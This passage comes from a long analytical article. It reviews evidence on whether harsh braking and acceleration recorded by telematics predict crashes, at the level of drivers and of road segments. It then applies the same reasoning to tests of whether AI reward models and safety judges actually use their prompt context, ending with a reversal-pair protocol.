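Braking may still matter. The model also included a summary of how speed changed from one minute to the next, which gave weight to slowing down and was a significant predictor of claims (p = 0.01). That variable may have captured some of the information in harsh braking. The model doesn't settle the question of context either. The selection procedure dropped the shares of driving on urban roads and motorways, but the data included neither traffic nor weather, and a share of urban driving can't show whether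 a particular hard brake took place at a crowded junction or on an empty street.

### Comparing drivers who live and work in the same places

Winlaw, Steiner and colleagues (2019), in *Using telematics data to find risky driver behaviour*, went furthest in comparing similar drivers. They began with more than 28 million trips by about 29,400 vehicles in an insurance programme, nearly all recorded between July 2015 and April 2016. A device in each car recorded position and speed every second. They identified 28 cars in these data that had crashed.

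They used a case-control design, which medical researchers often use for rare diseases. For each car that crashed (a case), they looked for up to 20 similar cars that had not (the controls). Similarity depended on seven things:

- home location
- work location
- trips per week
- typical trip distance
- typical trip duration
- share of trips on weekdays
- share of trips in the daytime

The researchers did not know where the drivers lived or worked, so they treated the place where a car was parked longest as home and the place where it was parked second longest as work. Before choosing the closest matches for a crashed car, they excluded cars whose home was more than 40 km from its home or whose workplace was more than 50 km from its workplace. The final sample had 576 cars, including the 28 that had crashed.

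Winlaw and colleagues then scored every trip for acceleration, braking, speeding and cornering. They used a formula to assign a penalty to each second of driving, then added up the penalties and divided by the length of the trip, rather than counting events above a threshold. For each behaviour, they calculated six summaries per car, such as the average, the 90th percentile and the variability between trips, giving 24 measures in all. For the cars that crashed, they used only trips before the crash, so the crash itself could not inflate the scores.

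Winlaw and colleagues chose among the 24 measures using the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets those of the least useful measures to zero. It selected only overall speeding and the variability of the acceleration score, and no measure of braking or cornering. They then dropped acceleration variability because its p-value was 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05.

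The remaining effect, for speeding, was large. Moving from the 25th to the 50th percentile of speeding raised the risk of a crash by about 30%, and moving from the 50th to the 75th raised it by about 53%. The coefficient's standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 96% for the second figure. That interval is probably too narrow, because it does not account for speeding having been selected from 24 candidates.

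The study can't show that controlling for where people drive removes a link between braking and crashes, because it has no unmatched comparison. If Winlaw and colleagues had found a link among all 29,400 cars and then seen it disappear after matching, context would be the natural explanation. But braking might have failed to predict these 28 crashes even without matching.

The braking scores also differ from an ordinary count of harsh events. The penalty formula treated ramps and roundabouts differently from other roads, so it accounted for a little of the context before the matching started. The speeding score accounted for more, because it compared the car's speed with the posted limit at each moment. That may explain why only the speeding score was still associated with crashes after the matching, though a single study with 28 crashes is weak evidence for this.

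The method of finding crashes is another weakness. Winlaw and colleagues had no insurance claims, so they used an algorithm to look for extreme motion, then checked each candidate against its location and later signs such as towing. This method finds only severe crashes and doesn't show who was at fault. Some controls may therefore have had undetected minor collisions, which would make cases and controls look more alike than they were. Any false alarms that passed the checks would probably have come from cars with violent braking, which would have made a link with harsh braking easier to find, but the study found none.

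Finally, the matching was approximate. Two people who live 20 km apart can have very different commutes, and the researchers did not match on traffic. They also had no weather data, which they thought could improve the analysis because aggressive driving is more dangerous in bad conditions.

### Adding the weather

Reig Torra, Guillen and colleagues (2023) included weather but no measure of harsh events in *Weather Conditions and Telematics Panel Data*. They followed 20,784 drivers in Spain for seven months, during which 512 had at least one at-fault liability claim. Their measures of behaviour were distance driven in cities, average speed in cities and maximum speed on motorways. They added each province's monthly average wind speed, temperature and hours of sunshine one at a time, and had no data on rain.

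Only wind had a clear effect in the main models. Each additional kilometre per hour of average wind speed was associated with about 9% more at-fault claims. However, a monthly average for a whole province is a crude measure, because a driver who skids during the one storm of a calm month is recorded as having had good weather.

The coefficients for behaviour hardly depended on which weather variable was in the model. For each extra 1,000 km of city driving a month, the coefficient was 0.79 with wind, 0.79 with sunshine and 0.80 with temperature, which corresponds to about 2.2 times as many at-fault claims. The paper has no model without a weather variable, so it doesn't directly show how adding one changes the coefficients. But sunshine and temperature had so little effect on at-fault claims that the models containing them are close to having no weather variable, and using wind instead barely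 changed the behaviour coefficients.

The results changed much more when Reig Torra and colleagues gave every driver their own baseline, so that the model compared a person's months with one another. The coefficient for city driving fell from 0.79 to 0.07, and the coefficient for maximum motorway speed went from slightly positive to slightly negative. Most of the original link therefore came from stable differences between people, which could include skill, temperament or where they live.

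The link between city driving and claims may also depend on context, in this case the amount of sunshine. In a model of all claims, including calls for roadside assistance, city driving had almost no link with claims in months with six hours of sunshine a day. In months with ten hours a day, an extra 1,000 km of city driving was associated with about 25% more claims. This pattern was not statistically significant for at-fault claims.

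None of this shows whether bad weather explains the link between hard braking and crashes. To find out, researchers would need a dataset with harsh events, claims and the weather during each trip.

### What 28 crashes can and cannot rule out

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it. A rough calculation shows which is more likely for Winlaw and colleagues. With N cars, of which a share p crashed, the standard error of a coefficient in this kind of regression is about

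1 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

when the behaviour is measured in standard deviations. With 576 cars and 28 crashes, that is 0.19. An estimate has to be about twice as large as its standard error to be significant, which here means an apparent increase of at least 46% in the odds of a crash for each standard deviation of the behaviour.

If one standard deviation more hard braking raised the odds of a crash by 30%, a study of this size would find a significant effect only about 27% of the time. An increase that large would matter a good deal to an insurer. Even if the true increase were 50%, the study would miss it nearly half the time. Detecting the 30% increase 80% of the time would take about 120 crashes, each with 20 controls.

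This calculation is generous because it assumes the researchers test one behaviour on its own. Winlaw and colleagues had 24 overlapping measures, and the LASSO tends to keep one of several similar measures and drop the others. A zero coefficient means that the measure did not improve predictions enough to outweigh the LASSO's penalty.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. If only estimates above 46% can be significant, any significant estimate of a true 30% effect will be too high. The figure for speeding may be too high for this reason, and Winlaw and colleagues ask for confirmation in other data.

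The Romanian result for braking was also non-significant, but it is more informative than the matched study's, which can't rule out a large effect. With about 650 claims, Chan and colleagues could estimate the difference between light and heavy users of the brakes to within several percentage points. Their interval makes a large extra effect of harsh braking unlikely, at least at a threshold of 0.5g and after accounting for speed patterns and time of day.

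Researchers still have few crashes to study. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that telematics trips usually lack labelled outcomes, and that this has led researchers to look for risk in the driving signals themselves. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the protocol for a randomised trial with new teenage drivers, uses hard brakes per 100 miles as its measure of crash risk in the first months after licensing. This keeps the trial to a manageable size, but a fall in hard braking would imply fewer crashes only if the training changed whatever links the two.

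### Braking has better support than acceleration

The table lists the main evidence, roughly in order of how well each study controlled for context.

| Study | Outcomes | Context controls | Hard braking | Hard acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simons-Morton and colleagues | 36 crashes, 238 near-crashes | None beyond mileage | Correlation 0.71 | Correlation 0.25, or 0.75 by rank |
| Miller and colleagues | 1,836 crashes, 6,881 near-crashes | None in the correlations | Correlation 0.79, partly circular | Correlation 0.41, about zero given braking |
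| Driessen and colleagues | 420 damage incidents | Night driving, average speed, truck size | Coefficient 0.21, or 0.10 by rank | Not measured directly |
| Chan and colleagues | About 650 claims | Time of day; road type considered but dropped | About 5% more claims, p = 0.13 | Never selected |
| Winlaw and colleagues | 28 severe crashes | Home, work and trip pattern | Not selected | Variability only, p = 0.085 |

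The evidence supports some link between harsh braking and crashes. Studies have found it among American teenagers, Dutch truck drivers and Romanian policyholders, at thresholds from 0.15g to 0.5g. An insurer without better information can reasonably use braking to predict claims. There is much weaker evidence that people who brake hard more often are worse drivers than others on the same roads. The link is smaller or uncertain in the studies with better controls, but those studies also differ from the others in their outcomes, thresholds and number of crashes, so context may not be the reason. A fair guess is that a modest effect remains after controlling for context.

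The evidence that harsh acceleration predicts crashes is weaker. Ma and colleagues found a link with hard starts, and the teenagers' ranks suggest one too. But in the SHRP 2 data the link seems to come from people who also brake hard, and Chan's selection procedure never selected acceleration. The nearest equivalent in the Dutch data, time spent at very high engine torque, had a correlation of −0.07 with damage incidents, though a heavy load can also cause very high torque.

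The exception is the matched study, where acceleration did better than braking. The acceleration measure that nearly held up there was how much a driver's score varied from trip to trip, which is different from a high count of hard starts. Someone who always pulls away briskly would have a high count and low variability. These studies therefore give an insurer that already counts hard braking little reason to count hard acceleration too.

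## The same events as a measure of the road

Road engineers also count harsh events, but by stretch of road instead of by driver, to find the junctions and merges that need work. Crash records take longer to identify these places, because a quiet road can go years without a reported crash, while hard braking shows up within weeks. Studies of roads also give an idea of how much a driver's count depends on where they drive.

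### Hard braking and crashes in California and Virginia

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and three universities, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data are from September 2025 and came from cars navigating with Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, give the threshold for hard braking as 3 metres per second squared, or about 0.31g, which is close to Tesla's. The crash data cover ten years and include about 1.3 million crashes in California and 430,000 in Virginia.

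Li and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. In outline, the model is

expected crashes = traffic volume × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁ × log(hard-braking rate) + other terms)

The model measures exposure as traffic volume times segment length, so a long or busy segment doesn't look dangerous just because more driving happens there. Its other terms cover road type, number of lanes, changes in that number, ramps and curvature. The paper's abstract lists slope and speed among the controls, but the table of results has no coefficient for either. The model doesn't include weather.

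The coefficient on the log of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia (95% interval roughly 14% to 21%) and 1.4% more in California (0.4% to 2.4%). Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a tiny effect can be significant. In California, hard braking has very little association with crashes once the model accounts for road type and ramps. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the gap between the states, but they don't test any of these explanations.

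The study avoids the circularity that affects near-crashes, because hard brakes from September 2025 can't be part of crashes that happened years earlier. But the comparison only picks up things that stay the same for years, such as the layout of a junction.

The method works especially well at one freeway merge near San Francisco. Traffic joining Highway 101 from Highway 880 has to cross traffic leaving in the other direction, with about 100 metres between the two ramps. The merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years. A road agency could have spotted it from a month of braking data, because its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways, which put it in the top 1% of all segments in the state.

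But Li and colleagues chose this example because of its crashes, and they don't report how many other segments with extreme braking were dangerous. Braking also explains little of the danger in their own California regression. A 70-fold increase in the braking rate multiplies expected crashes by only 1.09 (70 to the power 0.02), while the presence of a ramp multiplies them by about 3.5.

### Which roads, and which events

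Some of the other road studies find a much stronger link, but they count braking differently. *Hard-Braking Events Sample Data Evaluation* (Yang and Bian, 2026), a University of Georgia memo for the state's transport department, had the broadest controls. It compared one week of hard braking with three months of crashes on 142,819 road segments, and accounted for traffic, speed, curves, the road surface, rain, wind and near-freezing hours. Doubling the number of hard brakes went with about 41% more crashes. The memo used the raw number of hard brakes, not a rate per mile, so a high count could partly mean that a segment was busier that autumn than its annual traffic figure suggests. The 41% therefore isn't comparable with Virginia's 17%.

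The same problem could be worse in *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026), whose abstract mentions no control for traffic volume. The paper covers about 45,000 crashes on New Jersey interstates, which it divides into one-mile segments. Each additional harsh brake on a segment, at a threshold of about 0.2g, went with roughly 1% more crashes. Without a control for traffic volume, a busy mile would have more harsh brakes and more crashes than a quiet one even if both were equally safe for each car.

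*Driver Behavior Indices from Large-Scale Fleet Telematics Data as Surrogate Safety Measures* (Alrassy, Smyth and Jang, 2023) compared the rates of hard braking and hard acceleration on each New York street with its crash rate. The data covered 1.36 million collisions and 4,500 city-owned cars, which logged about 10 million hard brakes and 9 million hard accelerations above 0.18g over 18 months. On highways, the rank correlation with crash rate was 0.14 for braking and 0.09 for acceleration. On other roads, it was 0.33 for braking and 0.38 for acceleration. Both measures were better guides to crash rates on other roads than on highways, with braking slightly better than acceleration on highways and slightly worse elsewhere.

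Alrassy and colleagues analysed the two kinds of road separately and adjusted only for traffic volume, dividing events and crashes by the number of vehicles. Because they did not adjust for segment length, some of the correlation could arise because longer segments have more hard braking and more crashes. The results also varied within the city. Away from highways, the correlation for braking was 0.51 in Manhattan and 0.11 on Staten Island.

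Elsewhere, hard braking seems to be at least as informative on fast roads as on other roads. In *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure*, Joshi, Bamney and colleagues (2025) found a significantly larger coefficient for hard braking on freeways than on other roads. In Georgia, the rank correlation was 0.41 on interstates and 0.36 on arterials, the main roads between neighbourhoods.

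Where on the road a driver brakes also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of hard braking and rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with these crashes. A plausible reason is that drivers who brake hard that far back have met an unexpected queue, while those who brake near the line are often just stopping for a red light. Eight junctions are too few to settle this, but a driver's score that counts every hard brake equally doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

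*The Harsh Truth* examines which features of Milan's streets are associated with harsh events. It uses 3.4 million harsh events on 24,673 street segments during six weeks of 2023. The data come from an Italian insurer's telematics branch, which has devices in 4.2 million vehicles nationwide. Streets with above-median harshness scores were on average about 9 metres wider than the rest. They also had more pedestrian crossings and bus stops, and more open views.

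According to the abstract, these patterns hold after controlling for exposure. But the comparison splits streets by their total score without adjusting for traffic, and wide streets with bus stops tend to be busy. Better evidence comes from a prediction model that included exposure, in which traffic lights, street width, bus stops and crossings were still among the most useful predictors.

In a regression that controlled for exposure, speed limit, number of lanes and road width, harshness scores were 19.5% higher on streets with a painted cycle lane than on streets with a physically separated cycle path, and 11.5% higher where cyclists shared the road with cars. The reported interval for painted lanes, 17% to 22%, is too narrow because the regression treats 84,118 three-metre pieces of street as separate observations, although neighbouring pieces belong to the same street. The study had no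 crash data, so it can't show whether streets with more harsh events are more dangerous.

### Why a link between roads is not a link between drivers

Suppose every driver is equally careful, and merges have more hard braking and more crashes than straight roads. An engineer comparing roads would find a strong link between braking and crashes, but an insurer comparing drivers on the same routes would find none, because the drivers' counts would differ only by luck. The road studies are compatible with this extreme case, and Arora and Li write that their results "do not draw conclusions about location-independent driving behavior risk".

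The reverse inference fails too. In the invented example below, each cell gives hard brakes per 1,000 km, followed by crashes per million km.

| | Town street with many stop signs | Fast rural road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful driver | 10 brakes, 1 crash | 2 brakes, 3 crashes |
| Rough driver | 20 brakes, 2 crashes | 4 brakes, 6 crashes |

On either road, the rough driver brakes hard twice as often as the careful one and crashes twice as often. But the town street has five times as much hard braking as the rural road and only a third of the crashes. Someone who compared the two roads would conclude that hard braking is a sign of safety.

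In New York, Alrassy and colleagues noticed high rates of harsh events in quiet residential areas, where drivers pick up speed on an empty street and then brake hard for the junction. Few of them crash, because there is hardly any other traffic.

*Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* explains that the ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups, and that the atomistic fallacy is the opposite mistake. In the classic example of the ecological fallacy, the sociologist W. S. Robinson found that US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, but the data on individuals showed the opposite pattern, as *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts.

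*A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, 2006) simulates encounters in which a child runs into a residential street and an approaching car either stops in time or doesn't. Because the collisions are simulated, their true causes are known. Raising the average speed on a street raised the chance of a collision there. But when Davis compared 25 streets, using their actual traffic, the coefficient for average speed was about a third of its standard error, indistinguishable from zero. Traffic volume differed up to tenfold between the streets, and average speed at most twofold, so the differences in volume hid the effect of speed.

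Combining data from different places can even reverse an effect. In another of Davis's examples, a lower speed limit cuts the share of encounters that end in a collision from 1.0% to 0.5% on one street and from 6.5% to 5.5% on another. With the two streets combined, the share appears to double, from 1.8% to 3.6%, because most encounters under the new limit took place on the more dangerous street. Similarly, a driver who becomes gentler on every kind of road can still get a worse score after moving to the city.

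The size of a correlation also depends on the units compared. Yang and Bian sorted Georgia counties into ten groups by social vulnerability. Within these groups, the correlation between a county's hard brakes and its crashes ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, but between road segments it was only 0.25 to 0.42. A large county has more hard brakes and more crashes, so the higher figures are weak evidence about any particular road and even weaker evidence about a driver.

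Hard acceleration provides some evidence that measuring roads can give different results from measuring drivers. Among the American drivers in the SHRP 2 data, hard braking correlated much more strongly with crashes and near-crashes than hard acceleration did. On New York's city streets, acceleration had a slightly stronger correlation than braking. A street where cars constantly stop and start will have plenty of both, whoever is driving.

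### The driver who has to use a bad merge

Someone who commutes through the merge between Highways 101 and 880 will record some hard brakes that have more to do with the merge than with their driving. For a rough estimate, suppose they drive through it 250 times a year, covering 100 metres each time, and otherwise drive 10,000 miles on average California freeways. They then drive about 15.5 miles a year in the merge. If they brake hard there 70 times as often per mile as on other freeways, those miles add as many hard brakes as 1,085 ordinary miles would, raising their annual count by about 11%.

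An insurer could rightly reply that this driver is more likely to crash. That justifies a higher price, though not a worse grade. But it doesn't show that the driver's hard braking is a good measure of the extra risk.

The California regression suggests that the merge has nearly four times as many crashes per mile as a freeway segment with average braking and no ramp. At four times the average crash rate, the 15.5 miles would add only about 0.6% to the driver's expected crashes, compared with 11% to their hard brakes. The true increase in crashes may be higher, because a regression can miss what makes one place unusual, but it is very unlikely to be near 11%. To reach 11%, the crash rate would have to be 70 times the average, as the hard-braking rate is. The merge has one crash every six weeks, so a rate that high would mean only about 1,100 vehicles a day used it. That seems far too few,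 since Li and colleagues describe the two freeways as the busiest in the San Francisco Bay Area.

One bad merge therefore makes a modest difference to a driver's annual count. The average rates from Li and colleagues show that the mix of roads a driver uses matters far more. They report braking rates to only one significant figure, so the ratios between road types are approximate.

| Road type | Hard brakes per 1,000 miles (California / Virginia) | Crashes per million miles (California / Virginia) |
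| --- | --- | --- |
| Local roads | 30 / 20 | 7.5 / 6.8 |
| Arterials | 30 / 30 | 7.0 / 8.1 |
| Highways with junctions | 20 / 2 | 6.2 / 6.4 |
| Freeways | 3 / 3 | 5.1 / 2.1 |

Arterials have about ten times as much hard braking per mile as freeways in both states. Their crash rate is about 3.9 times as high in Virginia but only 1.4 times as high in California. An insurer that treated hard brakes as proportional to risk would overcharge people who drive mainly on arterials in both states, and by much more in California. Virginia's highways with junctions have less hard braking than its freeways but three times the crash rate. The braking figure could be a misprint, since California's figure for the same type of road is ten times higher. If it is correct, an insurer that counted hard brakes would undercharge people who use those highways.

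Some of the hard braking at a bad merge is due to how people drive. A driver who leaves a long gap there will probably brake hard less often than one who follows closely. The road studies can't measure this difference because they add up everyone's braking on each segment. But their averages do show how much hard braking is normal in a given place, which a driver's own count can't.

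## Testing whether a reward model uses its context

An insurer can't replay one hard brake on a different road to see how the score changes, but the developer of a reward model can run the equivalent test in seconds by keeping the responses fixed and changing the prompt. Researchers have done this in four ways: removing the prompt, swapping in another one, changing one decisive fact, and using pairs of responses whose correct ranking reverses between two prompts. Removing or swapping prompts needs no new labels, but the results are hard to interpret. Reversal pairs take more work, but a score that doesn't depend on the prompt can't do better than chance on them.

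In all of these tests, the gap between two responses' scores matters most for training, because a change that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

### Removing the prompt

If a reward model ranks responses the same way without the prompt, it may not be using the prompt. But the ranking could also stay the same because the responses contain the same information as the prompt, or because the prompt asked for what the model would have scored highly anyway.

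Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test on four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong, not from human preferences, and estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. The study used five sets of problems, from school word problems to olympiad questions. It compared the scores the same solutions received with the original question, with no question, with a question from another problem (shuffling), and with random numbers in place of the real ones.

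In one experiment, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over four of the five problem sets.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | With the question | Question removed | Question shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
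| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama, scoring whole solutions | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring step by step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(The paper prints 64.7 for the larger Skywork model with shuffled questions, but its four results average 64.5.)

The smaller Skywork model seems to work almost as well without the question. Selection added 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it, though so small a gain leaves little room for a difference to show. On MATH500, the same reward model did slightly better without the question, by 86.0% to 85.4%, a difference of three of the 500 problems.

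The Llama reward models give a more sensitive test, because they chose among solutions from a much weaker language model. Selection by the model that scores whole solutions added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so removing the question reduced the gain by almost 30%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. The drop may also be small because a worked solution often restates the problem. Suppose a question asks how many pencils remain after a shop buys 3 boxes of 12 and sells 5. A solution might read "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31". Someone with only the solution could reconstruct most of the question, and would notice if the solution gave 3 × 12 as 38. They would miss the error if the solution misread 12 as 21 but made no other mistakes. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many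 of the wrong solutions misread the question, as well as on whether the reward model uses the question.

The shuffling results support this explanation. A reward model that ignored the question would pick the same solution whether the question was correct, missing or from another problem. But shuffling removed nearly all of the larger Skywork model's gain, and with both Llama models it made selection slightly worse than no selection. At least three of the four models must therefore have been using the question when they had one, though it seems to have been largely redundant for them.

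Answers to everyday requests often restate less of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and rescored the responses with six general-purpose reward models. With the original prompts, the average score for each prompt's responses correlated with how highly people rated them, at 0.40 to 0.58. With the fixed instruction, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.15. The prompt clearly affected the scores, but this result compares different prompts and doesn't show how much the prompt affects the gap between two responses to the same one.

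### Swapping in another prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model at the time, on pairs of responses from two preference datasets. For each pair, they calculated the gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected response, first with the original prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. With the random prompts, the gaps stayed centred near their original values.

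This seems to conflict with a swap experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. Their six reward models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so they were evidently very good at detecting mismatched prompts.

Both results can be true. Suppose two responses score 6 and 4 with their own prompt, and 1 and −1 with an unrelated one. Each response scores higher with its own prompt, so the reward model passes the second test perfectly. But the first response leads by 2 points with either prompt, so the prompt doesn't affect which response wins.

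Training permits this because there are so many possible responses that each pair usually appears in the preference data with only one prompt. The training loss falls whenever the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows, whatever the reason. If the same two responses never appear under a different prompt, nothing directly penalises a gap that would be wrong there. An insurer would have a similar problem separating the driver from the road if each customer drove on only one road.

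There is still some indirect pressure to use the prompt, as in the earlier example about length. But a large model may be able to get many of the short-answer cases right from other features of the responses.

The swap experiment suggests that much of the gap was prompt-free reward, the part of a score that depends on the response alone. Mao and colleagues estimate this part and use it to guide training. It is less clear how often this part leads to a wrong choice. When a prompt is unrelated to both responses, there is usually no right choice between them, and if one of two pancake recipes contains a dangerous mistake, it is reasonable to prefer the other even when the prompt is about tax. The experiment also used datasets that QRM-Llama3-8B had been trained on, so the model may have memorised some of the preferences, and the gaps on new responses could depend more on the prompt.

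The test is more informative when the substitute prompt is closer to the original. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried prompts with similar wording, prompts of similar length, and related tasks written by a language model. Replacing the original prompt with an unrelated one lowered a response's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model, and replacing it with a related task lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.6. So the models could usually distinguish a response to the right task from a response to a related one. This doesn't show that the prompt changed the order of two responses.

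### Changing one decisive fact

Editing a prompt changes the right answer but keeps the prompt meaningful. When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in a mathematics question, the scores changed more than when they removed the question or replaced it with one from another problem. The effect was largest on the school word problems.

A working reward model should react this way, because if the question now asks about 7 boxes of pencils, a solution that starts with 3 × 12 is wrong even if it looks tidy. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models only check whether a solution is internally consistent. However, the study measured the absolute size of the change, which doesn't show whether the scores of originally correct solutions fell as they should. It also didn't test selection with altered numbers, and there may have been no correct solution left to select.

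An edit can also add a fact that the scorer lacks. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as judges of whether a user's request was safe. Such judges are not always reward models, but developers often use them in the same role. One dataset contained 194 English requests with slang or references to events from after July 2024, which would not have been in most of the judges' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. An explanation taken from a different request made no notable difference.

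The explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The judges could probably interpret most of the local terms without them. So when adding a fact doesn't change a judge's verdict, this is evidence of context-blindness only if the fact was new to the judge and should have changed the verdict.

### Reversing the right answer

A reversal test removes most of this ambiguity. It uses two responses and two contexts, as in the datasets that Pitis and colleagues built, and a different response is better in each context. A reward model that ignores the context scores the same response higher in both, so it is right only half the time.

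In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a large test on this principle. It has 1,097 sets of four responses, which differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

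A reward model that ignored the prompt would get 50% of pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 70% and 49%. A model that used the prompt correctly in 40% of comparisons and ignored it in the rest would also score 70%, although real errors presumably don't follow such a simple pattern. A best score of 70% is poor given that the prompts were written to make the preference clear. But the test covers only style, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. People inspected a random 20% of the data.

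*RMGAP* also includes three phrasings of every prompt and measures how often a reward model ranks the four responses in the same order under all three. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is worth reporting only alongside accuracy. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation, which can also serve as reward models, had consistencies of 56% and 59%, similar to those of the best conventional reward models, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

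Mao and colleagues describe a quicker way to make reversal data. They took existing preference pairs and added an instruction to the prompt that reversed the preference. The instruction asked for the shortest possible answer if people had preferred the longer response, and for the longest possible answer if they had preferred the shorter one. Anyone with a preference dataset could make thousands of these test items in minutes. But the items would test only whether the reward model follows an explicit instruction about length, and a model could pass while missing subtler facts about the user.

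Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy in the judge's instructions so that some of the correct verdicts were reversed. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

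The same study shows that a removal test can mislead. Deleting the standard safety policy changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. That result alone might only mean that the policy matched what the judges had learned in training. But when given altered policies that differed from their training, the judges still tended to follow their training.

Misunderstanding the policies does not fully explain the judges' rigidity. When the instructions asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", with the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The developers of some safety judges may want this rigidity, because a judge that follows any policy is easier to manipulate, but the rigidity is a serious problem for a company that thinks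 it is applying its own policy.

An average over both directions of a reversal can hide a similar fault. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models, tested as judges with explicit criteria for what counted as better, could handle criteria pointing in either direction but were clearly less accurate when the criterion went against the majority's preference. A judge that was right 90% of the time in one direction and 60% in the other would still average a respectable 75%.

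### Agents and the state of the task

For an AI agent, the context includes earlier actions and their results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that many current reward models were developed for mathematics and code, and argues that those for agents should also use records from the agent's environment.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models and language-model judges compare two complete records of an agent's work. The records averaged about 11 turns, and the longest had 64. Every type of evaluator had substantial difficulty, and accuracy fell sharply on long records. An evaluator needs the context to recognise some of the mistakes in the worse records, such as claims that contradicted a tool's output or plans that the agent kept after the user changed a requirement.

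But both records in a pair have the same task, user request and available tools. The benchmark therefore measures whether an evaluator can recognise better work in a given situation, not whether its preference changes when the situation does.

A reversal test for agents could change one line of a tool's output. Suppose one agent deletes a folder of old files after trying to back it up, and another stops to ask the user for help. Deleting the folder completes the task if the output shows that the backup succeeded, but stopping is better if the backup failed. Each agent's actions would be the same in both versions, so a reward model could prefer the better agent each time only by using the tool's output.

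### Whether reasoning before scoring helps

Newer reward models often write out a judgement, sometimes with reasoning, before choosing or scoring a response. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model that receives the prompt and both responses together may depend less on prompt-free preferences, but they did not test this.

Zhou and Li's results are not encouraging. A conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters got 70.0% of pairwise comparisons right. Qwen3-235B, a language model almost 30 times the size, got 69.8% when asked to rank all four responses. Qwen3-235B also gave the same ranking under all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time, against 58% for the smaller model. Swapping the third- and fourth-placed responses is enough to count as inconsistency, but this strict standard applies equally to both models.

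The two models also differ in size, training and how they produce a ranking, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which judges assessed responses using supplied context. The best judge was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, but its accuracy barely reached 55%. So the evidence doesn't show that reasoning fixes the problem, though the newest models might do better. A more direct test would be to run the same model on the same reversal pairs with reasoning switched on and off.

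### A short protocol

A developer who can run only one of these tests should use reversal pairs. Each item needs two prompts that differ in one decisive fact and two competent responses, A and B. People who know the subject should confirm that A is better under prompt 1 and B under prompt 2 before the reward model scores anything.

The main statistic should be the share of items that the reward model gets right under both prompts. A model that ignores the prompt gets 0%, one that guesses at random gets 25%, and a perfect one gets 100%. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the first two, because both get 50%.

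It is also useful to report how far the prompt moves the gap:

context effect = [r(x1, A) − r(x1, B)] − [r(x2, A) − r(x2, B)]

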